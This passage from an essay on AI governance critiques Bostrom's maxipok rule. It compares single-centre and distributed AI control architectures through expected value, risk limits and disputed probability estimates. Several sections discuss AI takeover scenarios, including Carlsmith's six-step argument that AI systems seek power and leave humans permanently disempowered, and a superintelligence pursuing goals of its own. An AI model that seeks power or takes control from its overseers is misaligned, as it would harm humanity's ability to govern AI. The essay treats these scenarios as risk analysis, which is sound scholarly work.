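MacAskill and Assadi give two further arguments that do not depend on which defence of Dichotomy someone prefers. The first is that different groups may end up controlling different parts of the universe. If groups that use their resources well control 30% of all resources and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future will be worth about 30% of what it could have been. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any existential catastrophe. This is also a reply to Bostrom's point about convergence, because some groups might never come close enough to a good society to converge on one. The argument is weaker if value has a low upper limit, unless some of the groups produce things that are actively bad.

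A commenter who appears to be Jordan Arel, a researcher on what Arel calls "deep reflection", is sympathetic to the claim about the best uses of resources but reaches a similar conclusion about division. Arel thinks most of the value of a future without existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity finds a thorough process for working out what to do, and on what percentage of resources, anywhere from zero to a hundred, people use in line with the result.

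The commenter who thought people's moral views might converge argued that dividing resources finely enough would support Dichotomy, because the differences between groups would average out. Suppose there are 10,000 groups with equal resources, and each has an independent 30% chance of using them well. The share of resources used well would nearly always be between 29% and 31%, so almost all surviving futures would be about equally good, and surviving until the division would matter most.

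The weak point is the assumption that the groups are independent. Groups from one civilization would take its values and institutions with them, so a change made before they separate could affect every group. If it raised each group's chance from 30% to 40%, the whole future would be a third better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a change like this, strengthening better moral outlooks before people settle space. Their argument also requires such changes to last, which some people doubt.

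They also argue that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely to be true, and expects futures to be spread evenly between bad and good if it is false, should give substantial probability to futures in the middle.

MacAskill and Assadi note that if the best futures would be far better in a world where Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Checking this requires comparing amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed way of doing so. One method assumes that the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same size in every theory. Another assumes this of some small difference, such as how much worse the world is if somebody stubs a toe. None of the methods they consider makes the best futures better if value has a ceiling than if it has none. But two methods,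 including the one with the stubbed toe, give extra weight to the view that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi do not trust this result, because the same reasoning gives even more weight to ever more extreme versions of that view.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose that on one view the best use of resources is ten times as good as the usual ones, on another it is a thousand times as good, on a third a hundred thousand times, and so on, with each view a tenth as likely as the one before. Each step multiplies the value by 100 and the probability by a tenth, so every view adds ten times as much expected value as the last. The total grows without limit, and the views that seem least likely matter most. To prevent this, our confidence would have to fall by more than a factor of 100 at each step, and MacAskill and Assadi do not think anyone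 knows enough to justify that.

This is a problem for expected value in general, including when people use it to correct maxipok. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger offers an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. If the victim's doubts do not grow with the size of the promise, the stranger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. The philosopher Richard Chappell is inclined to treat astronomical stakes in such cases as a sign that the probability is proportionately small, but he finds the astronomical stakes of existential risk much more credible.

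Using maxipok to choose a control architecture gives some protection against arguments that rely on tiny chances of enormous value, because all OK outcomes count the same. Suppose an advocate of a national AI project claims that the project has a one-in-a-million chance of creating a future a billion times better than ordinary free survival. If ordinary free survival is worth 1, that chance adds 1,000 to the project's expected value, far more than any difference in the risks of takeover or tyranny could. Under maxipok, it adds nothing. This protection is limited, though, because people who care about existential risk on account of the astronomical number of future lives already rely on multiplying small changes in probability by enormous values.

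### Maxipok as a heuristic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, pointed out in a comment that *Against Maxipok* had replaced Bostrom's instruction with a claim about the world. He also objected to calling maxipok false, because it is a heuristic and heuristics are not true or false. He wrote that a heuristic should be judged by how often it gives good answers, compared with other heuristics the same people might reasonably use. He distinguished the heuristic from "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone with impartial aims should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. He has argued against strong maxipok himself, because other heuristics may be more effective.

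Strong World Government does not refute maxipok, since Bostrom never claimed that the rule always gives the right answer. But a heuristic can be good in general and bad for a recognizable type of decision. Someone choosing between research on asteroids and research on pandemics can probably ignore trajectory impact, because neither project would greatly change how society works. Trajectory impact is harder to ignore when deciding who controls AI, because that decision could change how people live even if no catastrophe happens.

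Cotton-Barratt also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins that would predictably keep civilization from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so people who follow maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He stressed "most", and accepted that a universe split equally between a civilization that does good things and one that does not would be an exception.

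In Strong World Government, MacAskill and Assadi assume that the world government is certain to make the future 5% worse. But the same expected loss could come from a 5% chance that the government becomes a tyranny that destroys all the future's value. In that case the probability of an OK outcome is 95% with the world government and 99% without it, and maxipok gives the same answer as expected value. The two rules conflict only over losses too small to count as existential catastrophes.

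It is hard to say how common such losses are. In a comment on the forum, MacAskill gives a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilization. He expects that an AI that took power from humanity would still settle space. If humans died out, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable.

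These figures do not show that most of what is at stake lies outside existential risk, because an AI takeover that ruined the future would fall into MacAskill's second group and would also be an existential catastrophe. How far maxipok would mislead people depends on how much of his 50% consists of such disasters rather than smaller changes.

Cotton-Barratt's remaining complaint was that even if some actions are better than the ones maxipok favours, people still need a practical way to find them. MacAskill and Assadi offer some suggestions, such as delaying irreversible decisions and requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically. They also want altruists to work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. But Cotton-Barratt pointed out that they do not directly argue that people would do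 better by pursuing these aims than by following maxipok.

This matters less when a government only has to compare a short list of architectures. The harder question is whether it can estimate K well enough to improve its decision. Overestimating K by 10% for one architecture has the same effect as underestimating its risk by about nine percentage points, which could easily exceed the real difference between the options. That is a good reason to leave K out when nobody knows which architecture would lead to the better future. But leaving K out assumes it is the same for both, so it is a mistake when there is good evidence of a difference.

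A reader of *Against Maxipok* raised the more basic complaint that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Stopping AI development might be safer, or it might be safer to continue and solve the technical problems before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. Switching to expected value would not help, because that calculation also includes P.

### Expected value in the invented example

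In the invented example from the first section, single-centre control leads to free survival 86% of the time and to permanent tyranny 10% of the time. For distributed control the figures are 89% and 2%. Suppose free survival is worth 1, extinction or AI takeover is worth 0, and permanent tyranny is worth t. The expected values are

Single-centre control: 0.86 + 0.10t

Distributed control: 0.89 + 0.02t

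Distributed control is better if 0.03 is greater than 0.08t, that is, if t is below 0.375. On these numbers, someone who thinks life under a permanent tyranny would be at least 37.5% as good as free survival has no reason to prefer distributed control. If tyranny is worse than extinction, t is negative, and distributed control has a larger advantage.

So far, free survival has been assumed to be equally good under both architectures. The last column of the table shows how much its value under distributed control would have to change for the two architectures to have equal expected value.

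| Value of tyranny (t) | Single-centre control | Distributed control | Change that makes them equal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 7.9% fall |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 3.4% fall |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.894 | 1.6% fall |
| 0.375 | 0.8975 | 0.8975 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.1% rise |

At t = 0, anything more than a 3.4% fall reverses the ranking. With single-centre control as the baseline, distributed control has an existential impact of 0.03. A 3.4% fall in the worth of free survival gives it a trajectory impact of 0.89 × (−0.034), or about −0.03, which cancels the gain. (When t is not zero, one has to use the full sums, because the two-part formula treats every existential catastrophe as worthless.)

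MacAskill and Assadi, however, worry that centralized power would make even a surviving future worse. If free survival under single-centre control were worth 5% less, as in Strong World Government, distributed control would be better for any t below about 0.91.

Free survival might be worth less under distributed control because it more often follows a recoverable catastrophe. In the example, 19% of all outcomes under distributed control are free survival after such a catastrophe, compared with 6% under single-centre control. If a recoverable catastrophe reduces the value of the long-term future to less than about 77% of what it would have been, single-centre control has the higher expected value at t = 0. MacAskill expects that a civilization recovering from a catastrophe would have worse values than today's, because the present world is unusually democratic and liberal. Others have challenged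 this view, and he does not think the case for it is very strong.

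## Harms the rule does not count

Under maxipok, a harm matters only if it changes the probability of existential catastrophe. The rule therefore leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers, injustices in societies that survive, and how terrible an existential catastrophe would be for anyone who lived through it. Trajectory impact mostly concerns the distant future, but many of these harms would fall on people alive today.

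### Disasters that humanity survives

If two architectures have the same existential risk, Maxipok gives no reason to prefer one over the other, even if one is far more likely to lead to a recoverable catastrophe. In the invented example, the chance that humanity suffers a recoverable catastrophe and survives it free is 6% under single-centre control and 19% under distributed control. If such a catastrophe kills 200 million people, the expected deaths are 12 million and 38 million respectively. The difference of 26 million expected deaths does not affect how Maxipok ranks the two architectures.

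A government could break exact ties in existential risk by choosing the architecture with fewer expected deaths, but such ties are rare. Otherwise, under maxipok, any difference in existential risk outweighs the 26 million deaths. If distributed control had a 0.1 percentage point lower risk of extinction and the same risk of every other existential catastrophe, it would save an expected 8 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, less than a third of the number lost to recoverable catastrophes. Extinction risk would have to be about 0.33 percentage points lower for distributed control to save as many present lives as it lost.

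The case for accepting this trade depends on how many future lives it would save. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate of how many people could live in the future, cutting existential risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth ten trillion lives. In Thorstad's simple model, with a billion lives per century and a 20% risk in every century, the same cut is worth only five million lives, and the trade is a bad one.

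Bostrom acknowledges that non-existential disasters look small from this point of view. He notes that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show up on a graph of world population over the last century.

Bostrom could reply that the rule is "an aid to prioritization", and that a donor who funds research on existential risk and leaves famine relief to others does not cause a famine. This reply is less convincing when a government chooses a control architecture. That choice affects how likely the recoverable catastrophe is, so the government cannot leave the 26 million deaths for somebody else to consider.

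A better reply is that smaller disasters also affect existential risk. Bostrom argues that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves, though that effect could be good or bad. A disaster that killed 200 million people might start a war or destroy the institutions that keep AI under control. It might also frighten governments into taking existential risk seriously, which Bostrom calls the "worst possible way for our minds to be concentrated".

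Suppose each recoverable catastrophe had a 1% chance of leading to an existential one, and the original estimates had missed this. Recoverable catastrophe is 13 points more likely under distributed control, so the correction would add 0.13 points to distributed control's existential risk relative to the other architecture. That is enough to cancel a 0.1-point advantage. To cancel the three-point advantage that distributed control has in the original example, the chance of escalation would have to be about 23%.

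But under maxipok the deaths would still count only through their after-effects. If the disaster made the survivors more careful, that would count in favour of the architecture that caused it. The reply shows that someone who follows maxipok will often want to prevent smaller disasters, but not that they will give the right weight to the deaths those disasters cause.

### Injustice and accumulating harms

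An architecture can also harm people without killing anyone. AI systems can discriminate, expose private information, help governments spy on their citizens and put people out of work. Researchers usually call these social or ethical risks and treat them separately from existential ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that this separation is a mistake.

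She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event would cause it, such as a superintelligence turning the world's resources to some goal of its own. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little damage but the total may do irreversible harm.

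Her main illustration is an imagined world in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. In this world, fake images and stories have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

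An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse during the blackouts, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organize a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Most of these problems would have been manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to contain.

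Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but under maxipok it matters more whether the collapse would be permanent. Bostrom points out that people might eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why people would not rebuild, for example because the disaster destroyed a resource they needed.

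*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 position paper, argues that the harms AI already causes can make other existential risks worse, even if those harms would not bring down civilization by themselves. For example, they might leave governments less able to cooperate when a more dangerous technology arrives. The paper leaves it to later research to estimate how likely this is.

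Kasirzadeh also recommends different institutions for the two hypotheses. She recommends central control to prevent a decisive catastrophe, similar to the international system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative catastrophe, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor a different sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches. Her network is different from distributed control, because many regulators could monitor a single AI project. Secrecy would make this monitoring difficult, which is a reason to prefer an open project.

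If Kasirzadeh is right, people who follow maxipok have a reason to care about surveillance and mass unemployment, but that reason is only as strong as the contribution of these harms to existential risk. Police who use a biased AI system to target a small minority could ruin thousands of lives, yet under maxipok this injustice would count for almost nothing unless it made a global collapse noticeably more likely.

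Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are more concerned with who makes these judgements. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that much of the study of existential risk depends on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines utilitarianism, longtermism and the hope that technology will transform humanity. Few people hold these views, and those who do are not representative of everyone whose future is at stake. Cremer and Kemp want more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. Their criticism applies to the choice of a control architecture, since officials who just chose whichever had the lowest estimated existential risk would impose it on people who might care more about liberty or equality.

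Bostrom anticipated part of this criticism. He thinks most of the world's population would plausibly support reducing existential risk if they thought about it carefully, so someone who believes in democratic decisions has a reason to support it too. But people can want their government to reduce a risk without wanting that aim to override all their other aims.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

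Some critics go further and argue that talk of existential risk makes present harms worse by distracting people from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds several doubtful. One doubtful step is the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and argue for self-regulation.

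Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

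Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the average change in these ratings among people who read about existential risks. A dash means no result is available.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
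| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both results in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in the second remained statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about them and, in the first study, about immediate harms too. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just short of the usual standard for significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

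This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years, and ordinary people's opinions do not determine how governments spend money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

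Someone who applies maxipok consistently may also deliberately shift attention away from smaller harms. Bostrom suggests in a note that society might keep its total concern about risk roughly constant but give existential risk a larger share, and so worry less about smaller dangers, such as terrorist attacks that kill a few thousand people. He offers this as a possible way to keep speculative fears from leading to oppressive security measures. But a regulator who followed the suggestion would have less time for present harms, whatever Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought about them.

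### Fates worse than extinction

Existential catastrophes also differ enormously in how bad they are. On Bostrom's scale of severity, they are all at least "crushing", the level that includes death. He says in a note that, on some theories of value, some conditions are much worse than death, so one could add a level of "hellish severity", but he does not explore this possibility in the paper. Maxipok would count a hellish future as an existential catastrophe, but as no worse than painless extinction.

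Researchers call the danger of such futures a suffering risk, or s-risk. An s-risk is usually defined by scale, as the possibility of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann, in *A Typology of S-Risks*, classifies them by cause:

- **Incidental:** suffering is a side effect of something people want for another reason, as in factory farming, where farmers want cheap meat and not pain.
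- **Agential:** somebody causes suffering deliberately, perhaps out of cruelty or hatred, or to carry out a threat.
- **Natural:** suffering happens without anyone causing it, as it does among wild animals, and might exist on a much larger scale elsewhere in the universe.

Both single-centre and distributed control could lead to s-risks. With single-centre control, a sadistic dictator who could never be removed would be an agential risk. With distributed control, rivals might threaten each other with terrible suffering and sometimes carry out the threats. They might also create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them badly to save money, which would be an incidental risk.

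If permanent tyranny is worth −1 in the invented example, where free survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected values are

Single-centre control: 0.86 − 0.10 = 0.76

Distributed control: 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.87

Distributed control leads by 11 points of value, compared with 3 points under maxipok. Both rules rank distributed control higher, so here maxipok only understates its advantage.

Maxipok and expected value can also disagree. Suppose extinction or AI takeover had a 13% chance under distributed control instead of 9%, which reduced the chance of free survival to 85%. Maxipok would now favour single-centre control by one percentage point. But if tyranny were worth −1, single-centre control would have an expected value of 0.76 and distributed control 0.83. Maxipok would recommend the wrong architecture whenever tyranny was worth less than −0.125, which is only slightly worse than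 extinction.

The obvious solution is to give worse catastrophes more weight. This requires judging how bad each one is, and maxipok was useful partly because it avoided such judgements. It also brings back the problem that MacAskill and Assadi raised about ceilings on value, since even a tiny chance of an enormous hell could dominate the decision.

Bostrom recognizes that people might prefer extinction to some futures. He says humanity should ideally have the means to end itself, in the fairly unlikely event that it decides after long deliberation that a quick end would be better. A permanent tyrant could take that choice away, which is another reason to treat tyranny as potentially worse than extinction.

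### Counting only people alive today

Many of the neglected harms fall on people who already exist, so one alternative is to judge policies by how they affect those people. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that even by this standard, governments spend far too little on preventing disasters. They use cost-benefit analysis, which many governments already apply to road safety and pollution.

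Here, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives at least a 17% chance of such an event over the next hundred years. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

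Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 points. They assume that a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the 330 million people in the United States. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth about $1.27 trillion. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year:

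$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive now, so the measures are worthwhile even if future generations do not matter. Under assumptions the two consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which the paper defends mainly as a low bar. We can also learn little about AI in particular from the calculation, because at most $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics.

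Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government that acted on the astronomical value of the future would have to impose extreme hardship on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would be permanently isolated from the rest of the world. Voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley think voters would accept cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk almost as much. Governments could go further, for example by building refuges to help civilization recover, if people today were willing to pay for them.

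In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different conclusion by counting the same people. He asks when launching a superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence worked as intended, it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, with probability x, everyone would die at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

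(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. His later models include people's dislike of gambling with their lives and the chance to make AI safer by waiting. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers would learn most about safety once they had the system to study.

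In 2013, when he was considering all future generations, Bostrom called a delay of even several million years "brief". People alive today could miss the benefits of advanced AI if its launch were delayed by fifty years. The old, the sick and the poor have the strongest reasons to want an early launch, since they have less time left or less to lose.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's argument is narrower, since Bostrom writes that it does not by itself imply any particular policy. In a note with the paper, he says he had also planned to work out the best timing for minimizing existential risk, but had left this for future work that "might never get done". His model also measures people's interests mainly by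 the length and quality of their own lives, but many people care about what happens after they die and would not risk human extinction just to live longer.

The two approaches differ mainly in which harms of safety measures they consider. Shulman and Thornley consider the money spent, whereas Bostrom considers the people who would die while AI is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population. If a superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save present lives on balance only if the delay cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

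This gives governments another reason to care about how quickly each architecture would produce safe, useful AI. The 26 million extra deaths expected under distributed control are about as many as now occur in five months. If single-centre control delayed life-saving technology by longer than that, more people alive today could die from the delay than would be saved by preventing recoverable catastrophes. Under Maxipok, such a delay counts only if it becomes permanent or changes existential risk.

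Maxipok favours distributed control in the invented example, but counting harms to present people can also reverse that ranking. If AI takeover kills everyone, distributed control leads to 400 million more expected deaths from extinction or takeover than single-centre control does, and 26 million more from recoverable catastrophes. Judged only by deaths, single-centre control is clearly better. But it also puts 640 million more people, in expectation, under permanent tyranny. If living under tyranny is at least two-thirds as bad for each of them as dying, distributed control is better.

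## Limits on catastrophe and rules for disputed probabilities

A government that cares about both catastrophe and the harms maxipok leaves out could set a risk limit, a ceiling on the probability of a stated catastrophe. It could then choose among the architectures below the ceiling by other criteria, such as liberty, prosperity or expected deaths. Under maxipok, it would have to accept any loss in these areas for a slightly lower risk of existential catastrophe.

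### From safety first to risk limits

The idea has a history in finance. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a safety-first rule, under which investors pick the portfolio least likely to return less than some minimum. If R(a) is the return on portfolio a and d is the minimum, an investor should

minimize P(R(a) < d)

Roy's rule does not yet set a limit, and if falling below d means existential catastrophe, it is the same as maxipok. Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, suggest treating all returns below a survival threshold as equally risky, much as maxipok treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. This can encourage gambling. Suppose an investor needs £100 to avoid bankruptcy and can safely get £90. Roy's rule favours a long shot that might pay £100, because it counts losing everything as no worse than falling £10 short.

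Later economists turned Roy's probability of disaster into a constraint, so that the investor maximizes the expected return while keeping the chance of disaster below a chosen figure. This is called a chance constraint. For control architectures it would be

maximize EV(a), subject to P(C | a) ≤ α

where C is the catastrophe and α is its highest acceptable probability.

The result depends heavily on what C includes. In the invented example, the risk of extinction or takeover is 4% under single-centre control and 9% under distributed control, so a 5% limit on that risk allows only single-centre control, however bad a tyranny would be. If the limit is 12% and covers every existential catastrophe, including permanent tyranny, the totals are 14% for single-centre control and 11% for distributed control, so only the latter is acceptable. A government that imposed both limits would have to reject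 both architectures, then find a third or relax a limit.

Both architectures would meet a 15% limit on all existential catastrophes, so the choice between them would depend on expected value. As before, single-centre control would have the higher expected value if permanent tyranny were worth more than 37.5% as much as free survival.

A ceiling also makes tiny differences decisive. If the limit were 11%, and a new estimate raised the total for distributed control from 11% to 11.1%, the government would have to reject it even if it were far better in every other way. One way to avoid this is to put a price on risk instead:

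maximize EV(a) − c × P(C | a)

Here c is a penalty for catastrophe beyond the value it destroys. If c is zero, the rule is ordinary expected value. If c is extremely large and C covers every existential catastrophe, the rule is practically maxipok. To use the rule, the government has to defend a particular value of c, which may be no easier than defending a ceiling.

Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that maximizing expected utility puts an upper bound on how much one should sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe, and that the bound shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. In the simplest case, where a catastrophe is worth 0 and any other future is worth 1, removing a catastrophic risk of probability p is worth at most a fraction p of the future's value. MacAskill and Assadi's world government therefore failed on expected value, because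 it removed a 1% risk but sacrificed 5% of the future's value. A 0.5% limit on extinction risk would still require states to form that government if there were no other way to meet the limit. Someone who defends such a limit needs a reason other than expected value, such as a right not to have other people impose that much risk on everyone.

A limit must also state the period it covers. An architecture that stayed exactly at a ceiling of 0.1% a year for a century would have a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If the architecture lasted for thousands of years at the same annual risk, catastrophe would be almost certain.

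### How far the estimates differ

A limit is useful only if people can tell whether an architecture meets it. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, to estimate various risks of extinction. The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of exchanging arguments did little to close the gap.

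The institute later arranged a longer discussion between people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. These results suggest that well-informed people can discuss the subject at length and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. AI has changed a great deal since both exercises, so the figures themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

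A single person's estimate can also change quickly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for AI takeover into six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand the value of power and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
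3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until people have permanently lost almost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so Carlsmith can multiply all six. His result in April 2021 was about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable". By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

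Small changes in the probability of each claim can change the overall risk this much because the probabilities are multiplied. Giving each claim a 60% chance produces an overall risk of 4.7%, but 70% each produces 11.8%. Carlsmith's estimate also covers only loss of control to misaligned AI, so a government comparing architectures would need separate estimates for permanent tyranny and extinction through deliberate misuse.

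Some researchers decline to give a number. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how an initial failure might spread, escape intervention and leave no chance of recovery. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, since showing that an AI could cause a severe disaster does not show that recovery would be impossible. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning without such a list. It proposes systematically imagining disasters and then estimating their probability and cost. This would make the list longer, but nobody could know when it was complete.

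Experience will not settle the matter either. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss problems that larger samples cannot solve, such as being unable to observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. They are not writing about AI governance, but the same problem arises there. If the world adopts a single AI project and survives, nobody will see how several independent projects would have turned out.

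Carlsmith sympathizes with scepticism about forecasts but thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism". He points out that decisions about the future are often bets on it, even when no one states the probabilities.

### What the disagreement does to the example

Suppose the sceptics are closer to the truth, and the risk of extinction or takeover in the invented example is only a tenth of the original figure under each architecture. It becomes 0.4% under single-centre control and 0.9% under distributed control. If the difference goes to free survival and the risk of tyranny stays the same, the expected values are

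Single-centre control: 0.896 + 0.10t

Distributed control: 0.971 + 0.02t

where t is again the value of permanent tyranny compared with free survival. Distributed control is now better unless tyranny is worth more than about 94% of free survival. The next table adds a case in which the risk of takeover is twice the original figure.

| Extinction or takeover risk | All existential risk, single-centre | All existential risk, distributed | Single-centre control is better if t is above |
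|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A tenth of the original | 10.4% | 2.9% | 0.94 |
| Original | 14% | 11% | 0.375 |
| Twice the original | 18% | 20% | −0.25 |

Doubling the risk reverses the ranking under maxipok, and Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in about a year. A tenfold reduction is only slightly larger than the gap between the estimates of the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Both architectures meet the original limits of 5% on takeover and 12% on all existential catastrophes at a tenth of the risk, but neither meets either limit if the risk doubles.

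These calculations assume that distributed control always has 2.25 times the takeover risk of single-centre control. People also disagree about that ratio, and it matters at least as much as the overall level of risk.

Another response is to ignore risks that nobody can measure. Several prominent people have made this argument about catastrophic risks from AI. Lawfare describes the argument and considers a hypothetical agency whose researchers mostly believe a new technology is very dangerous but cannot say how dangerous. If the agency did nothing, it would be deciding to let people use the technology.

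Ignoring the risk of takeover would also favour one architecture over the other. If a government dropped takeover from the invented example because the figures were unreliable, it would estimate the chance of free survival at 90% under single-centre control and 98% under distributed control. It would then choose distributed control because it had effectively set the risk of takeover to zero.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance "cannot solely rest on probabilistic risk assessment" and that research into loss of control is itself a safeguard. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a government may have to choose an architecture before the results arrive.

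### Good enough on most estimates

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities. The rules mostly agree on first discarding any option that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Under Barnett and Scher's ratings, for example, this step would rule out the light-touch regime. The invented example is harder because distributed control has more risk of takeover but less risk of tyranny. Dominitz and Manski explain that there are reasonable ways to choose between the remaining options, but no single best one.

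In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing as a rule for deep uncertainty, in which the evidence is too poor to support one set of probabilities. A government using this rule would first decide what result is good enough. It would then identify every set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out, and choose the option that is good enough on the largest share of them.

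Analysts who use this approach often run many computer simulations. In an example that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, researchers compared climate policies across 1,611 plausible futures. They found that combining a carbon tax with technology subsidies could work better than a tax alone under certain conditions, such as when people learn about new technologies by adopting them.

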